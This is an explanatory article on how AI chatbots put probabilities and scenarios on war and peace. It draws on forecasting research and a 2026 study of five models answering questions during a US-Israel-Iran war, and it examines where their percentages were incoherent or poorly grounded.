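# How AI chatbots estimate the chances of war and peace, and how far their scenarios can be trusted

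## What does it mean to put a probability on a war?

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini readily answer questions about war and peace. When someone asks how likely a strike on Iran is, or whether a ceasefire will hold, they usually describe a few possible futures and give some reasons, often with a percentage for each future. A chatbot is the public version of a language model, a system that a company has trained to continue text, and many chatbots can also search the web. Private users and newspapers asked chatbots such questions before and during the war between the United States, Israel and Iran that began on 28 February 2026, and the answers they published are the best-documented examples so far.

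To judge those answers, a reader needs a few ideas that intelligence analysts, psychologists and weather forecasters developed for human judgement before chatbots existed. These ideas apply to a chatbot's estimates with little change.

### Forecasts and scenarios

A forecast gives the probability of an event, and someone can later check whether the event happened. "There is a 20% chance that US aircraft bomb a target in Iran by 30 June" is a forecast. A scenario is a story about how things might go, for example that the talks stall, a tanker explodes and hardliners gain ground in Tehran. Scenarios help people imagine what they had not thought of, but nobody can mark one right or wrong without a probability and a date.

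A chatbot will readily give a percentage for "Will the conflict escalate?", but nobody could score that forecast, because the question neither defines escalation nor sets a deadline. Readers would disagree about whether another exchange of missiles is enough or a third country's army has to join in. Without a deadline, a forecaster who predicted escalation can always say it is still coming. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) describe how forecasters whose predictions look wrong argue that the event almost happened, or that it will happen eventually. They also point out that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9.

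The remedy is to fix resolution criteria, meaning the wording and deadline that settle whether the event happened. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (Martin, 2026) gives an example from a large American forecasting study: "Will Serbia be officially granted EU candidacy by 31 December 2011?" In 1975, Zvi Lanir, then an official in the Israeli foreign ministry, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman asked experts about the consequences if peace talks with Egypt failed. *An Experiment in Decision Analysis in Israel in 1975* (Lanir and Kahneman, 2006) describes their stricter-sounding standard, the "clairvoyance test", which required that a clairvoyant be able to say unequivocally whether an event would occur. The test is hard to meet. Their final list of 22 events included all-out war with Syria, which more or less passes, but also a "general deterioration of American-Soviet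 relations", which surely does not.

Even a carefully worded question can lead to disputes over whether the event happened when money depends on the answer. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and others read the price as a probability. In January 2026, US special forces seized the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in Caracas. Traders had staked more than $10.5 million on whether the United States would invade Venezuela. Quartz reported that the prediction market Polymarket ruled that no invasion had taken place. Its contract required an offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela". Some traders called the ruling absurd.

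Weeks later the opening air strikes on Iran killed the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. According to Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei’s Time of Death Debated* (2026), Polymarket had still not paid out on 3 March because traders disputed whether he was "out" by the 28 February deadline. The rival market Kalshi settled at the last price before his death, under a rule for departures caused solely by death. The Defiant's *Kalshi Faces Backlash Over Khamenei Market Resolution* gives that price as 39.5% and reports that Polymarket resolved a similar contract to "yes". Some Kalshi traders sued, complaining that the company had not adequately disclosed the rule, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kalshi Sued Over Death Carveout in Iran Leader Prediction Market* (2026). Because markets can settle the same death differently, anyone comparing a chatbot's percentage with a market price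 first has to check that both refer to the same event.

### Words for odds

Many chatbot answers give the chance of war as a phrase instead of a number. American intelligence officers learned in 1951 that people can take the same phrase to mean very different odds. That March, they issued an estimate, NIE 29-51, which concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia that year by the Soviet Union's satellite states "should be considered a serious possibility". In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent recalls that the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds he had meant. Kent had meant about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the State Department's planners had read the phrase as much lower odds. He then asked his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates, who had all agreed to the phrase, what odds they had meant. Their figures ranged from about 20% to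 about 80%.

Kent's answer was a short table of equivalents.

| Phrase | Chance | Give or take about |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

Sherman Kent's first table of probability words had eleven grades. He dropped it because the evidence could not support such fine distinctions and readers would not take them in. The same problems may apply when a chatbot gives a figure as exact as 37%. Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called "poets", thought the project gave language a bogus precision, and the agencies never adopted the table as a standard glossary. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, David Wark reports a survey that found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement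 on other expressions.

But Kent reserved the word "possible", with no number attached, for events that matter but for which the evidence justifies no odds. Later forecasting tournaments instead required a number on every question. People can at least check numerical forecasts against what happened. Kent's worry still applies, though, because a percentage looks the same whether it rests on a lot of evidence or none.

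### A scenario tree, with invented numbers

A scenario tree is a set of branching futures in which each branch has a probability that depends on the branch before it. In an invented example, talks in a crisis fail with probability 0.6. If they fail, a strike follows with probability 0.5, and if there is a strike, a wider war follows with probability 0.4. The probability of a whole path is the product of the probabilities along it, so the path to a wider war has probability 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12.

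| Path | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Talks succeed | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Talks fail, no strike | 0.6 × 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Talks fail, strike, no wider war | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 | 0.18 |
| Talks fail, strike, wider war | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 | 0.12 |

The path to a wider war is the least likely of the four, but a writer would spend the most words on it, and no single step in it looks far-fetched. If the war also closes a major oil port, the story gets better, but if that detail has a probability of 0.5, the probability of the whole path falls to 0.06.

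The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman measured this effect in July 1982 on 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension. An invasion plus a suspension cannot be more likely than a suspension alone, because every case of the first is also a case of the second. Yet the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.47% for invasion plus suspension and 0.14% for suspension alone. No participant contradicted himself, because each saw only one version, but readers of a news analysis usually see only one too. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people find it natural to judge how likely an effect is *given* its cause, and that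 this higher figure raises their estimate of cause and effect together.

People make fewer errors about combinations of events when they count cases instead of estimating percentages. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage had had one and were also over 55, 65% gave the combination the higher figure. When they asked other students how many men out of 100, the share fell to 25%, and to 11% when students also estimated the number over 55 before the combination. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer later argued that such biases are not really biases. Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, replied that judgements of frequency show large errors too. Even so, it can still help a reader of scenarios to picture 100 such crises, where talks fail in 60, a strike takes place in 30 and 12 end in a wider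 war.

The 0.12 is the chance of only one route to a wider war, and there may be others. Suppose the chance of a wider war is 0.05 after successful talks and 0.1 after failed talks without a strike. Those routes add 0.02 and 0.03, bringing the total to 0.17. Tversky and Kahneman warn that scenarios bias judgment towards outcomes that need a series of likely steps, and away from outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways. The 0.12 is also sensitive to small changes in the three numbers used to calculate it. Raising each by 0.1 gives 0.21, which is nearly double.

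The probability of each branch is hard to estimate, even for people who know the region well. In the 1975 exercise, trained interviewers spent about three hours with each of 19 respondents and gave them elaborate instructions on conditional probability. The respondents judged that failed talks would make war more likely, but not a change of regime in Jordan or Saudi Arabia, although they would surely have agreed that a war would shake both governments. Rereading the report some thirty years later, Lanir and Kahneman concluded that the experts had judged the direct causal effect of failure on each event, which is an easier question than the one they were asked. The report's readers also had trouble with the estimates. The ministry's director-general remarked, "That is a small difference," when told that failure added ten percentage points to the chance of war with Syria.

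### Keeping score

A sensible starting point is the base rate, which is how often events of the same kind have happened before. If 6 of 40 past armed standoffs led to war within a year, again using invented figures, the base rate is 15%. The rate depends heavily on which events count as the same kind. If only 12 of those standoffs involved massed troops, and 4 of the 12 ended in war, a forecaster who sees troops massing might start from 33%.

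A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as predicted, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance occur. Weather forecasters are well calibrated, and Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, attribute this to explicit predictions and quick feedback. But a forecaster also needs to distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. If 15% of standoffs led to war, a forecaster who gave every standoff a 15% chance could be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone identify the most dangerous ones.

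The Brier score rewards both qualities. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Lower is better. Take three invented forecasts. A forecaster gives a ceasefire 80%, and it happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. She gives a strike 30%, and it does not happen: 0.3² = 0.09. She gives a blockade 60%, and it does not happen: 0.6² = 0.36. The average is 0.49 / 3, or about 0.16. Somebody who answered 50% to everything would score 0.25. (Some publications add up the gaps for "yes" and "no", which doubles every figure.)

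Squaring the error means a forecaster can expect the lowest penalty when she reports the probability she actually believes. If a strike has a 30% chance, the average penalty is 0.21 for saying 30%, 0.25 for saying 50%, and 0.30 for saying 0%.

A single outcome can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%. Suppose a chatbot gives a war a 30% chance and the war breaks out. The forecast could still have been sound, because events with a 30% chance happen three times in ten. If another chatbot had said 60%, the outbreak would favour the second forecast by a factor of two, which is only modest evidence.

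A run of forecasts is easier to test than a single one. If a forecaster correctly gives each of ten unrelated events a 30% chance, the odds against at least eight of them happening are about 630 to 1. That figure only holds if the events are unrelated. Ten questions about the same war tend to have linked answers, so a forecaster who does well on all ten may have been right about only one thing.

### What human forecasters have managed

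The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the first large test of experts on world politics and published it in 2005. Tetlock and colleagues report that he collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, on matters from the stability of multi-ethnic states to the risk of war between countries. According to Gardner and Tetlock, the average expert was only slightly more accurate than random guessing, and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models outperformed all the experts.

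The better experts differed from the worse ones in their style of thinking. "Hedgehogs" applied one big idea everywhere and tended to call things certain or impossible. "Foxes" drew on many sources, doubted themselves and often used the word "however". Their forecasts were better by a modest but real margin. The same signs are not a reliable guide to a chatbot's accuracy, because a language model can write like a fox without forecasting as well as one.

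Tetlock's experts had little reason to try hard, because he had promised them anonymity and there were no public winners. IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, gave forecasters a reason with a tournament that it ran from 2011. Five research programmes competed for the best Brier scores on more than 200 questions, including oil prices, Sino-Japanese clashes in the East China Sea and changes of leader in Russia and Zimbabwe. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. Its best methods were on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts. Any forecaster can score well on that measure if most of the dramatic events in the questions never happen, so comparisons between forecasters are more informative. By the team's own account, it outperformed the simple average of untrained people working alone by 60%, and the other teams by 40%.

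Training, teamwork and recruiting better forecasters each brought a gain of about 10%. Statistical methods for combining many people's forecasts brought by far the largest gain, 35% over a plain average. One step moved the average further from 50%, on the reasoning that when people each hold only part of the evidence, their combined forecast is too cautious. The version Martin applies to the project's data changes an average *p* to p^1.5 / (p^1.5 + (1 − p)^1.5), which turns 70% into about 78%.

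Each year the project also put its top 2% into elite teams of "superforecasters". Some experts expected their luck to run out, but in their second year they beat the accuracy targets that IARPA had set for the fourth. This is good evidence of skill, although Tetlock and colleagues concede that they do not know how the same people would have done without the flattering label. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts, but these concerned only 199 events, which limits what anyone can learn from them. The longest forecasts in the project's data looked 549 days ahead, so they are little help in judging forecasts of wars five years off.

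### Where a chatbot's percentage comes from

A chatbot produces "35%" the same way it produces the words around it. The language model takes in all the text so far, computes which fragments of text are likely to come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. These computations depend on its training, first on an enormous body of writing and then on examples and feedback that steer it towards useful answers. Training data stops at a certain date, the training cutoff, so for recent events many chatbots rely on retrieval, in which software fetches news or web pages and adds them to the model's input before it answers. The percentage may therefore follow a market price or an analyst's estimate on one of those pages, or the way people usually write about such crises. Normally no separate statistical model of war is involved, and the chatbot doesn't count past standoffs to obtain a base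 rate, even if its answer mentions one. Some products can write and run a small program, in which case the figure may come from a real calculation. The model's internal probabilities are the chances of the next fragment of text, so the chance that it writes "35" is different from the chance of a war. A number produced this way could still be good, as a well-read person's guess can be, but the only way to find out is to score many such numbers against what happened.

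## How does a chatbot build its scenarios?

A chatbot writes its scenarios the same way it writes its percentages, one fragment of text at a time. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) provides a detailed record of the results during a real war. The researchers questioned five language models about the fighting with Iran while it continued and kept the full answers.

They reconstructed eleven moments between 27 February, the day before the first strikes, and 6 March, when Iran apologised to its neighbours. They chose these by going through the news and asking five people in the Middle East which moments they remembered most vividly. For each moment they wrote three to five questions that later events could settle, such as whether Iran would try to disrupt shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. There were 42 of these in all. They also asked the same five open questions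 at every moment, including how the conflict might end. That made 97 questions for each model and 485 answers altogether.

Each query began with news articles that software had collected from 12 outlets, including Reuters, Al Jazeera and Fox News, published between 1 February and the moment in question. The software cut each article to 2,000 characters and listed them newest first, up to a limit of about 120,000 tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The researchers removed only articles with duplicate titles, so conflicting reports stayed in. The collection grew from 158 articles to 1,787. If later articles were about as long as the first batch, only about 300 would fit, so by 6 March the models almost certainly no longer received the original reports on February's negotiations.

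After the news, the models were asked to analyse the situation and where it might lead, and then to answer the question. The last line of the request was "At the end of your response, also provide the probability." The order matters because a model's own analysis is part of its input when it produces the percentage. The request also shapes the answer. One model's notes contained a plan to describe the situation, then its future direction, and then give an answer and a probability, which is the same order as the request.

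The researchers' setup differed from an ordinary chat in that they used a programming interface, gave the models no web search or standing instructions, and sent each question as a fresh query. They asked each question only once, with a setting that keeps randomness low. The same model might have written a different scenario if asked again, and the study can't show how different.

### Lists of futures and real trees

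The five models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Flash (in its smaller "Lite" version) and two Chinese models, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. Li and colleagues read all the answers and compared their styles. Claude and GPT-5.4 often separated the forces driving escalation from the constraints on it, then set out the paths that might follow. Gemini and Qwen more often combined politics, the region and the economy in one storyline. The difference is one of degree, since the one Gemini answer that the study prints in full has five numbered points. Style also didn't make much difference to the overall judgement. When the researchers asked whether Iran would retaliate against the strikes of 28 February, all five models gave a probability between 80% and 95%.

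GPT-5.4's answer to that question is a good example of the structured kind. It began with reasons to expect retaliation, such as Iranian officials' public promises and the damage that not responding would do to deterrence. It listed five forms that retaliation might take: missiles and drones against US bases, strikes on Israel, attacks by allied militias, disruption of shipping, and cyber operations. It then gave reasons for restraint, described calibrated retaliation as the "most plausible outcome", and added two less likely outcomes, no response and immediate regional war. It ended with a single figure, 80%.

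This looks like a scenario tree, but only the first fork has a number. GPT-5.4 put no figures on the five forms of retaliation, and they are not alternatives anyway, because Iran could hit a base and harass tankers on the same day. (Claude did give percentages for several sizes of retaliation.)

*Extended Scenario Bundle Analysis* (2026) sets out what a complete tree of a conflict requires. The analyst lists the actors and their options, follows every branch to an end point, ranks the end points by each actor's preferences, and puts a conditional likelihood on each step. She can then work out which path the actors would take if each followed its own preferences, and which path is most likely given the likelihoods of the steps. The two are easily mixed up in a chatbot's prose. For example, "Iran cannot afford to look weak" is a claim about what its leaders want, and it supports a high probability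 of retaliation only if they also have the means.

Software can do the arithmetic that a prose scenario leaves out. *Analytica* (2026) describes a system in which a language model splits a question into smaller claims and software combines their probabilities. In one version, the model writes a formula that joins the claims with "and", "or" and "not", and the software calculates "A and B" as A × B, and "A or B" as A + B − A × B. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strike could follow from a clash at sea (0.3), or from failed talks (0.4) together with a decision to act (0.5). The second route has a probability of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the total is 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.44. A reader who disagrees with this result can at least see which input they dispute. But the inputs may still be a model's guesses, and the formula assumes the claims are independent, although a clash at sea would probably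 wreck the talks too.

### Troops against talks

On 27 February the news contained strong signs of both military action and diplomacy. The United States had massed ships and aircraft near Iran, while Omani mediators reported "significant progress" in the talks between the two countries in Geneva. Li and colleagues asked whether Washington might put sanctions or diplomacy ahead of military action. Claude answered that it realistically could not, because the build-up had "created its own momentum and credibility requirements". GPT-5.4 interpreted the same build-up as a bargaining tool and wrote that Trump "appears to want leverage". Gemini also favoured diplomacy here, although it had argued much as Claude did when asked separately whether strikes were likely. Each question was a fresh query, so Gemini answered without access to its other answer.

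The strikes began the next day, so Claude's reading turned out better, but one outcome is little evidence that its readings of such signals are better in general. A government might order a large deployment before a war or tough negotiations, so the deployment is evidence of war only to the extent that it is more common before wars than before negotiations. A base rate would have helped, but the passages that Li and colleagues quote from the two models don't include one.

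The models disagreed again about whether Britain would join the war. Claude and GPT-5.4 emphasised that Britain had stayed out of the first strikes and had withdrawn its warships from the Gulf. Gemini pointed to the opposition politician Nigel Farage, who was urging the government to back the Americans. Li and colleagues suggest that Gemini gave too much weight to domestic politics, but GPT-5.4's estimate doesn't fit that explanation well. Judging by the study's accuracy scores, GPT-5.4 gave British involvement about a 55% chance, which is closer to Gemini's 65% than to Claude's 18%, though its reasons were apparently much the same as Claude's.

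Some of the reasons come straight from the articles. In June 2025 Iran had responded with restraint to American strikes on its nuclear sites, and several models argued that this precedent no longer held. Li and colleagues count this as evidence of reasoning beyond recent history. Claude argued that surviving one attack had freed Iran's leaders from their fear of total war. But in its full answer on retaliation, Claude credits that idea, in nearly the same words, to an analysis from Responsible Statecraft, an American foreign-policy magazine. Picking out a good analyst's point is useful, but it takes less insight than reaching it independently. Four of the five printed answers also quote the same Iranian statement, that there is "no such thing as a limited attack". Kimi attributes it to the Foreign Ministry's spokesman and Qwen to the foreign minister.

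### How one model settled on 90%

Some models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Qwen3.5 did so on the question of retaliation, and Li and colleagues print the text.

The model began by restating its task. It described the articles as "simulated future news from 2026", presumably because its training data ended earlier, and later wrote that it should treat that year as the present. It sorted the news by actor and date, then listed evidence for and against retaliation. The evidence for it included threats from Iran's leaders, rebuilt missile sites and an attack on a US base in Qatar in June 2025. The evidence against it included Iran's wish for a deal, its fear that the regime would collapse, and overwhelming American force.

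The next step in the model's reasoning was sound. The question was what Iran would do after a strike, and the model gave little weight to Iran's interest in a deal because a strike would end the opportunity for diplomacy. The experts in Lanir and Kahneman's 1975 exercise had trouble with this kind of conditional question.

The model then gave a range of 85% to 95% and wrote that it would pick a number "based on the weight of the evidence". It immediately quoted a "90% chance we see kinetic action", which was a source's estimate from 18 February for a different event, an American strike on Iran. The model wrote that the event was different, added that Iran's own rhetoric made retaliation a certainty, and settled on 90%. This step leaves out the fear of collapse and the American superiority in arms, which would still matter after a strike. After confirming the 90%, the model started listing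 quotations again to check that it had invented nothing. The text breaks off partway through that list, probably because it had reached the study's limit of 2,048 tokens, so the finished answer it had been drafting a plan for never appeared.

Qwen may have copied its 90% from a quotation about the wrong event, but 90 is also a round number and the midpoint of the range it had just given. The other four models received the same articles and ended up between 80% and 95% without mentioning the quotation. A model's written reasoning does not necessarily show what influenced its answer. Li and colleagues ran the question once, but someone could test the quotation's effect by changing its figure to 60%, running the question many times and seeing whether the answers fell.

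The text contains no calculation that leads to 90%. It cites one precedent, June 2025, and does not address how often states in Iran's position have hit back. The range follows a list of threats, and another model could have given 80% to 90% based on the same list.

### What counts as a global war?

At all eleven moments, Li and colleagues asked the open question of whether the conflict would escalate into a global war. They did not define "global war" or set a deadline, so the models supplied their own definitions and deadlines.

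At first the models used a strict definition of global war. GPT-5.4 defined it as a war in which several major powers joined the fighting, and rated China and Russia as unlikely to enter a war for Iran's sake. After the war spread to energy plants and shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, the models added a second term. Gemini still rated a traditional world war as unlikely, but now rated a "Globalized Regional War" as highly likely, citing effects on supply chains and energy markets that were already under way. By 6 March the answers had shifted to other dangers, such as Iranian commanders acting on their own, a stray missile hitting a Chinese tanker, or neighbouring states seizing territory if Iran collapsed.

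No model predicted a third world war, and Li and colleagues credit the models with avoiding sensationalism. They also see the new term as an advance in the analysis. This view has some merit, since the closure of a strait can do damage all over the world without Russian or Chinese soldiers taking part. But anyone who followed the answers from day to day could easily have been misled. A change from "unlikely" at the start of the week to "highly likely" at the end looks like a steep rise in danger, but the two phrases refer to different events, and the second had already partly happened. A question with resolution criteria, such as whether Russian or Chinese forces will exchange fire with American forces by 31 December, avoids this problem.

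### Missing branches

GPT-5.4's five forms of retaliation did not include attacks on oil and gas plants in the Gulf. On 1 March an oil refinery came under attack, and the next day Qatar halted its gas production because of attacks nearby. When asked a separate, related question, whether Gulf states could become direct targets, the model put the chance at about 65%, again judging by the study's scores. So a chatbot may leave out a possibility that it would call likely if asked.

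Human planners miss possible futures too. Scenario planning became well known through the oil company Shell, whose leaders had worked through a scenario of a supply disruption before the Arab oil embargo of 1973. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) sets out the usual criteria for scenarios. Each one should be plausible and consistent, bear on the decision at hand and challenge what the organisation expects, and the set should contain futures that really differ. A workshop usually produces three to five scenarios, and the participants' habits of thought influence which ones.

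Abdelwahed and colleagues built a program that uses no language model and searches for every ending its rules allow. They gave it six countries, their relations on 1 January 2021 and a limit of five events. Six countries make 15 pairs, which gives 2¹⁵ = 32,768 conceivable combinations of wars. The program could reach eight of these combinations, which involved five pairs of countries. By the start of 2026, three of the five pairs had fought: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. None of the other ten pairs had. The match is weaker evidence of predictive skill because the researchers published the program after those wars and chose its rules themselves. The program also gives no probabilities, so users can't learn from it which of the eight endings to worry about.

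Exhaustive search has gaps too. In June 2025 the war in Ukraine and the fighting between Iran and the United States were happening at the same time, but the program needs seven events to reach that ending. The plots can also be very strange. In the one that ends with Russia's attack on Ukraine, Ukraine first asks Iran for help against Russia. A language model would probably write a more believable story, but Abdelwahed and colleagues, citing earlier research, warn that such stories often become inconsistent.

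Scenarios are hardest to keep consistent when several actors respond to one another. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) tested models partly on Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and war. When a model had to build each prediction on its previous one, errors accumulated, especially if it also had to predict the other players' moves. Models with extra training for the task were more accurate when they predicted the situation 24 hours ahead directly than when they worked step by step. A long chain of moves and countermoves may therefore make a scenario more vivid but less accurate.

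This matters for "what if" questions. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) expresses the hope that machine-written scenario trees will show people which actions lead to better futures. Officials would find such trees useful. As Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a decision-maker who is given only a 20% probability learns little about whether a particular action would change it. But the Diplomacy test also included orders that no player had given. When these orders would have left the next board unchanged, even the specially trained models predicted a change more than half the time. If the same is true of real crises, a chatbot will tend to exaggerate what a strike or an ultimatum would achieve.

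### Familiar stories

A chatbot may tell much the same story when asked again. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) examined the answers of more than 70 models to 100 open-ended questions. Software represented the meaning of each answer as a list of numbers and compared the lists, giving pairs of answers with nearly the same content a score close to 1. Even with a setting meant to increase variety, 81% of pairs from the same model scored above 0.7. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) repeated the study across languages and included human answers.

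| Answers compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Same model | 0.857 |
| Different models | 0.750 |
| Humans | 0.657 |

So a user who wants another view gains more by switching models than by repeating the question, although different models still resemble one another more than people do. Neither study looked specifically at war scenarios, but their figures are a reason to be cautious about the proposal in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) to have a single language model play a whole panel of experts.

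Readers tend to find machine-written scenarios plausible but are less sure that they are original. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), 45 workers rated scenarios about the risks of AI in their own line of work, giving average scores out of 5 of 4.03 for plausibility and 2.96 for originality. A language model rated a much larger set at 4.81 for plausibility and 1.80 for originality. *The Time Machine* (2025) reports more favourable results from six trials of a scenario tool built on GPT-4, with 222 participants. More than 70% of the scenarios could stimulate discussion, and more than half contained new ideas. That is a good result for a workshop, where even a wrong scenario can start a useful argument, but it is little evidence of whether the scenarios included what later happened.

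How people use a chatbot also affects how varied its scenarios are. *Envisioning the Future Using Generative AI* (Zoccarato, Toletti and Lettieri, 2025) examines how innovation managers used ChatGPT to think about the future. Some delegated the whole task, some looked for confirmation of what they already believed, and others gathered information to support their own thinking. These habits influenced how deep and varied the results were, and whether ChatGPT challenged or reinforced the managers' assumptions.

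Intelligence analysts have long used exercises to break such habits. *Before the Action* (2026), a test of how well models come up with hypotheses, turns several of these exercises into instructions for a model. In a "premortem", the model must assume that its leading hypothesis is wrong and work backwards to what it misread or overlooked. In a "what-if analysis", it must assume a different outcome and find a path that leads there. For example, on 28 February a user could have told a chatbot to assume that Qatar would stop producing gas within three days, and asked how that might happen.

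## Do the numbers agree with one another, and do they survive a second question?

People can find errors in a chatbot's percentages before anyone knows how a crisis will end, because the percentages have to agree with one another. Percentages that follow the rules of probability are called coherent, and a few of these rules apply to most of what chatbots write about war.

If a list of futures covers every possibility and no two of them can both come true, their probabilities must add up to 100%. A 30% chance of a strike by Friday therefore means a 70% chance of no strike by then. A combination of events can't be more likely than any one of those events. A later deadline can't lower a probability, since a strike by the end of March is also a strike by the end of the year. A direct estimate of an event's probability must also match the one calculated from the different ways it could happen.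 Suppose talks fail with probability 0.6, and a strike follows with probability 0.5 if they fail and 0.1 if they succeed. The chance of a strike is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34, so a chatbot that gives those probabilities should also answer 34% when asked directly about a strike.

If a set of probabilities is incoherent, at least one of them must be wrong, though a coherent set can also be wrong. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) cites a proof that for any incoherent set of probabilities, at least one coherent set is closer to the true frequencies.

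### Claude's answer on retaliation

The longest answer that Li and colleagues print in full is Claude Sonnet 4.6's answer on whether Iran would retaliate for the strikes of 28 February. It ends with a 95% chance of retaliation, which it divides among four sizes of retaliation.

| Size of retaliation | Claude's description | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | Warning shots, minor activity by allied militias | 10% |
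| Moderate | Missiles at one to three US bases, militias activated | 35% |
| Significant | Strikes on several bases, threats to the Strait of Hormuz | 35% |
| Massive | Full regional war, closure of Hormuz, escalation on all fronts | 15% |

The four figures add up to 95%, which leaves 5% for no retaliation, so the breakdown is coherent on its own. But earlier in the same answer, Claude gave probabilities for particular actions that don't fit the breakdown. It put missile strikes on US bases across the Gulf above 90%, while the three categories that include such strikes add up to 85%. It gave full closure of Hormuz 20% to 35%, but closure appears only in the massive category, which has 15%. It gave an attempt to close or mine the strait 70% to 85%, but the two categories that mention the strait add up to 50%.

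In Claude's defense, the descriptions are only a few words long, and a moderate retaliation could perhaps include some mines. The gap on missile strikes is also small, at about five points. The gap on Hormuz matters more, because an oil trader who read one passage might think closure twice as likely as a trader who read the other.

A bigger problem is that the breakdown conflicts with the rest of the answer, which states as fact that Iran has already fired missiles at US bases in Bahrain, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait and Jordan. That is more than three bases, so the attacks had already exceeded the limited and moderate categories, yet these hold 45 of the 95 points. (The answer also names Mojtaba Khamenei as supreme leader, which the researchers' timeline dates to 3 March, so the input apparently included some later news.) Claude may have meant the breakdown to cover only further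 retaliation, but nothing in its answer indicates that.

The four sizes probably add up correctly because the model wrote them directly below the figure of 95%. The list of actions was further back in the text, and nothing in how a language model works forces it to make the sizes agree with that list.

### A strike and diplomacy at the same time

Two of the study's questions are set on 27 February, the day before the war. The researchers gave the models news articles up to that point and asked, in separate queries, whether the United States was likely to strike Iranian territory and whether it could put sanctions or diplomacy ahead of military action. Li and colleagues publish a score for each answer instead of the probability. The score is 1 − |p − y|, where p is the model's probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The United States did strike, so GPT-5.4's score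 of 0.75 means it gave a probability of 75%. The researchers counted the outcome on diplomacy as "no", so its score of 0.40 on that question means it gave a probability of 60%.

| Model | US strike | Diplomacy takes priority | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 85% | 41% | 126% |
| Qwen3.5 | 80% | 60% | 140% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75% | 60% | 135% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 36% | 126% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 75% | 65% | 140% |

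If a strike rules out diplomacy taking priority, the two probabilities should add up to no more than 100%, but for every model they add up to at least 126%. A user who asked only the first question would have expected war, but with three of the five models, the same user would have expected talks after asking only the second.

The models' answers are partly excusable because of how the questions were worded. Neither question had a deadline, and a government can put talks first for two weeks and then launch airstrikes. GPT-5.4's figures are coherent if it gave that sequence at least a 35% chance (75 + 60 − 100), which is not absurd for a government that was negotiating and massing aircraft in the same week. The models may also have read "could" as asking whether something was conceivable. Li and colleagues evidently treated the strikes as settling both questions, but the models couldn't have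 known that. Fairer questions would be whether American aircraft will bomb Iran by 31 March, and whether the two countries will sign an agreement by 31 March with no American attack before then.

### Checking thousands of forecasts

Two inconsistent answers may be due to chance, so researchers have built tests with many questions. For *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) took questions from forecasting sites and news articles, generated logically related ones, and put each to the model in a separate query. They tested most of their forecasters on 5,000 such groups of questions.

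They measured incoherence by how much money a clever opponent could make from it. Suppose a model gives each of the two big American parties a 60% chance of winning the next presidential election, and has to buy tickets at those prices that pay $1 if the party wins. It spends $1.20 and gets back at most $1. For an event with probability p and its opposite with probability q, the researchers' measure is

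−2 × ln( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) )

which is zero when p and q add up to 1. For 50% and 60% it comes to about 0.01, and the researchers counted anything at least that large as a failure. An error of the same ten points counts for more near certainty. Answers of 89% and 1% score about 0.057, since a forecaster who says 1% when it should say 11% is badly wrong about a rare event.

They published detailed results for o1-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. The examples in this table are invented.

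| Rule | Example | Failed, forecasting sites | Failed, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event and opposite add up to 100% | Strike, no strike | 58% | 52% |
| Rewording changes nothing | "Will X attack Y?", "Will Y come under attack from X?" | 56% | 53% |
| An event is no likelier than what it implies | Invasion, fighting | 27% | 18% |
| A combination stays within the limits its parts set | Strike and blockade | 24% | 23% |
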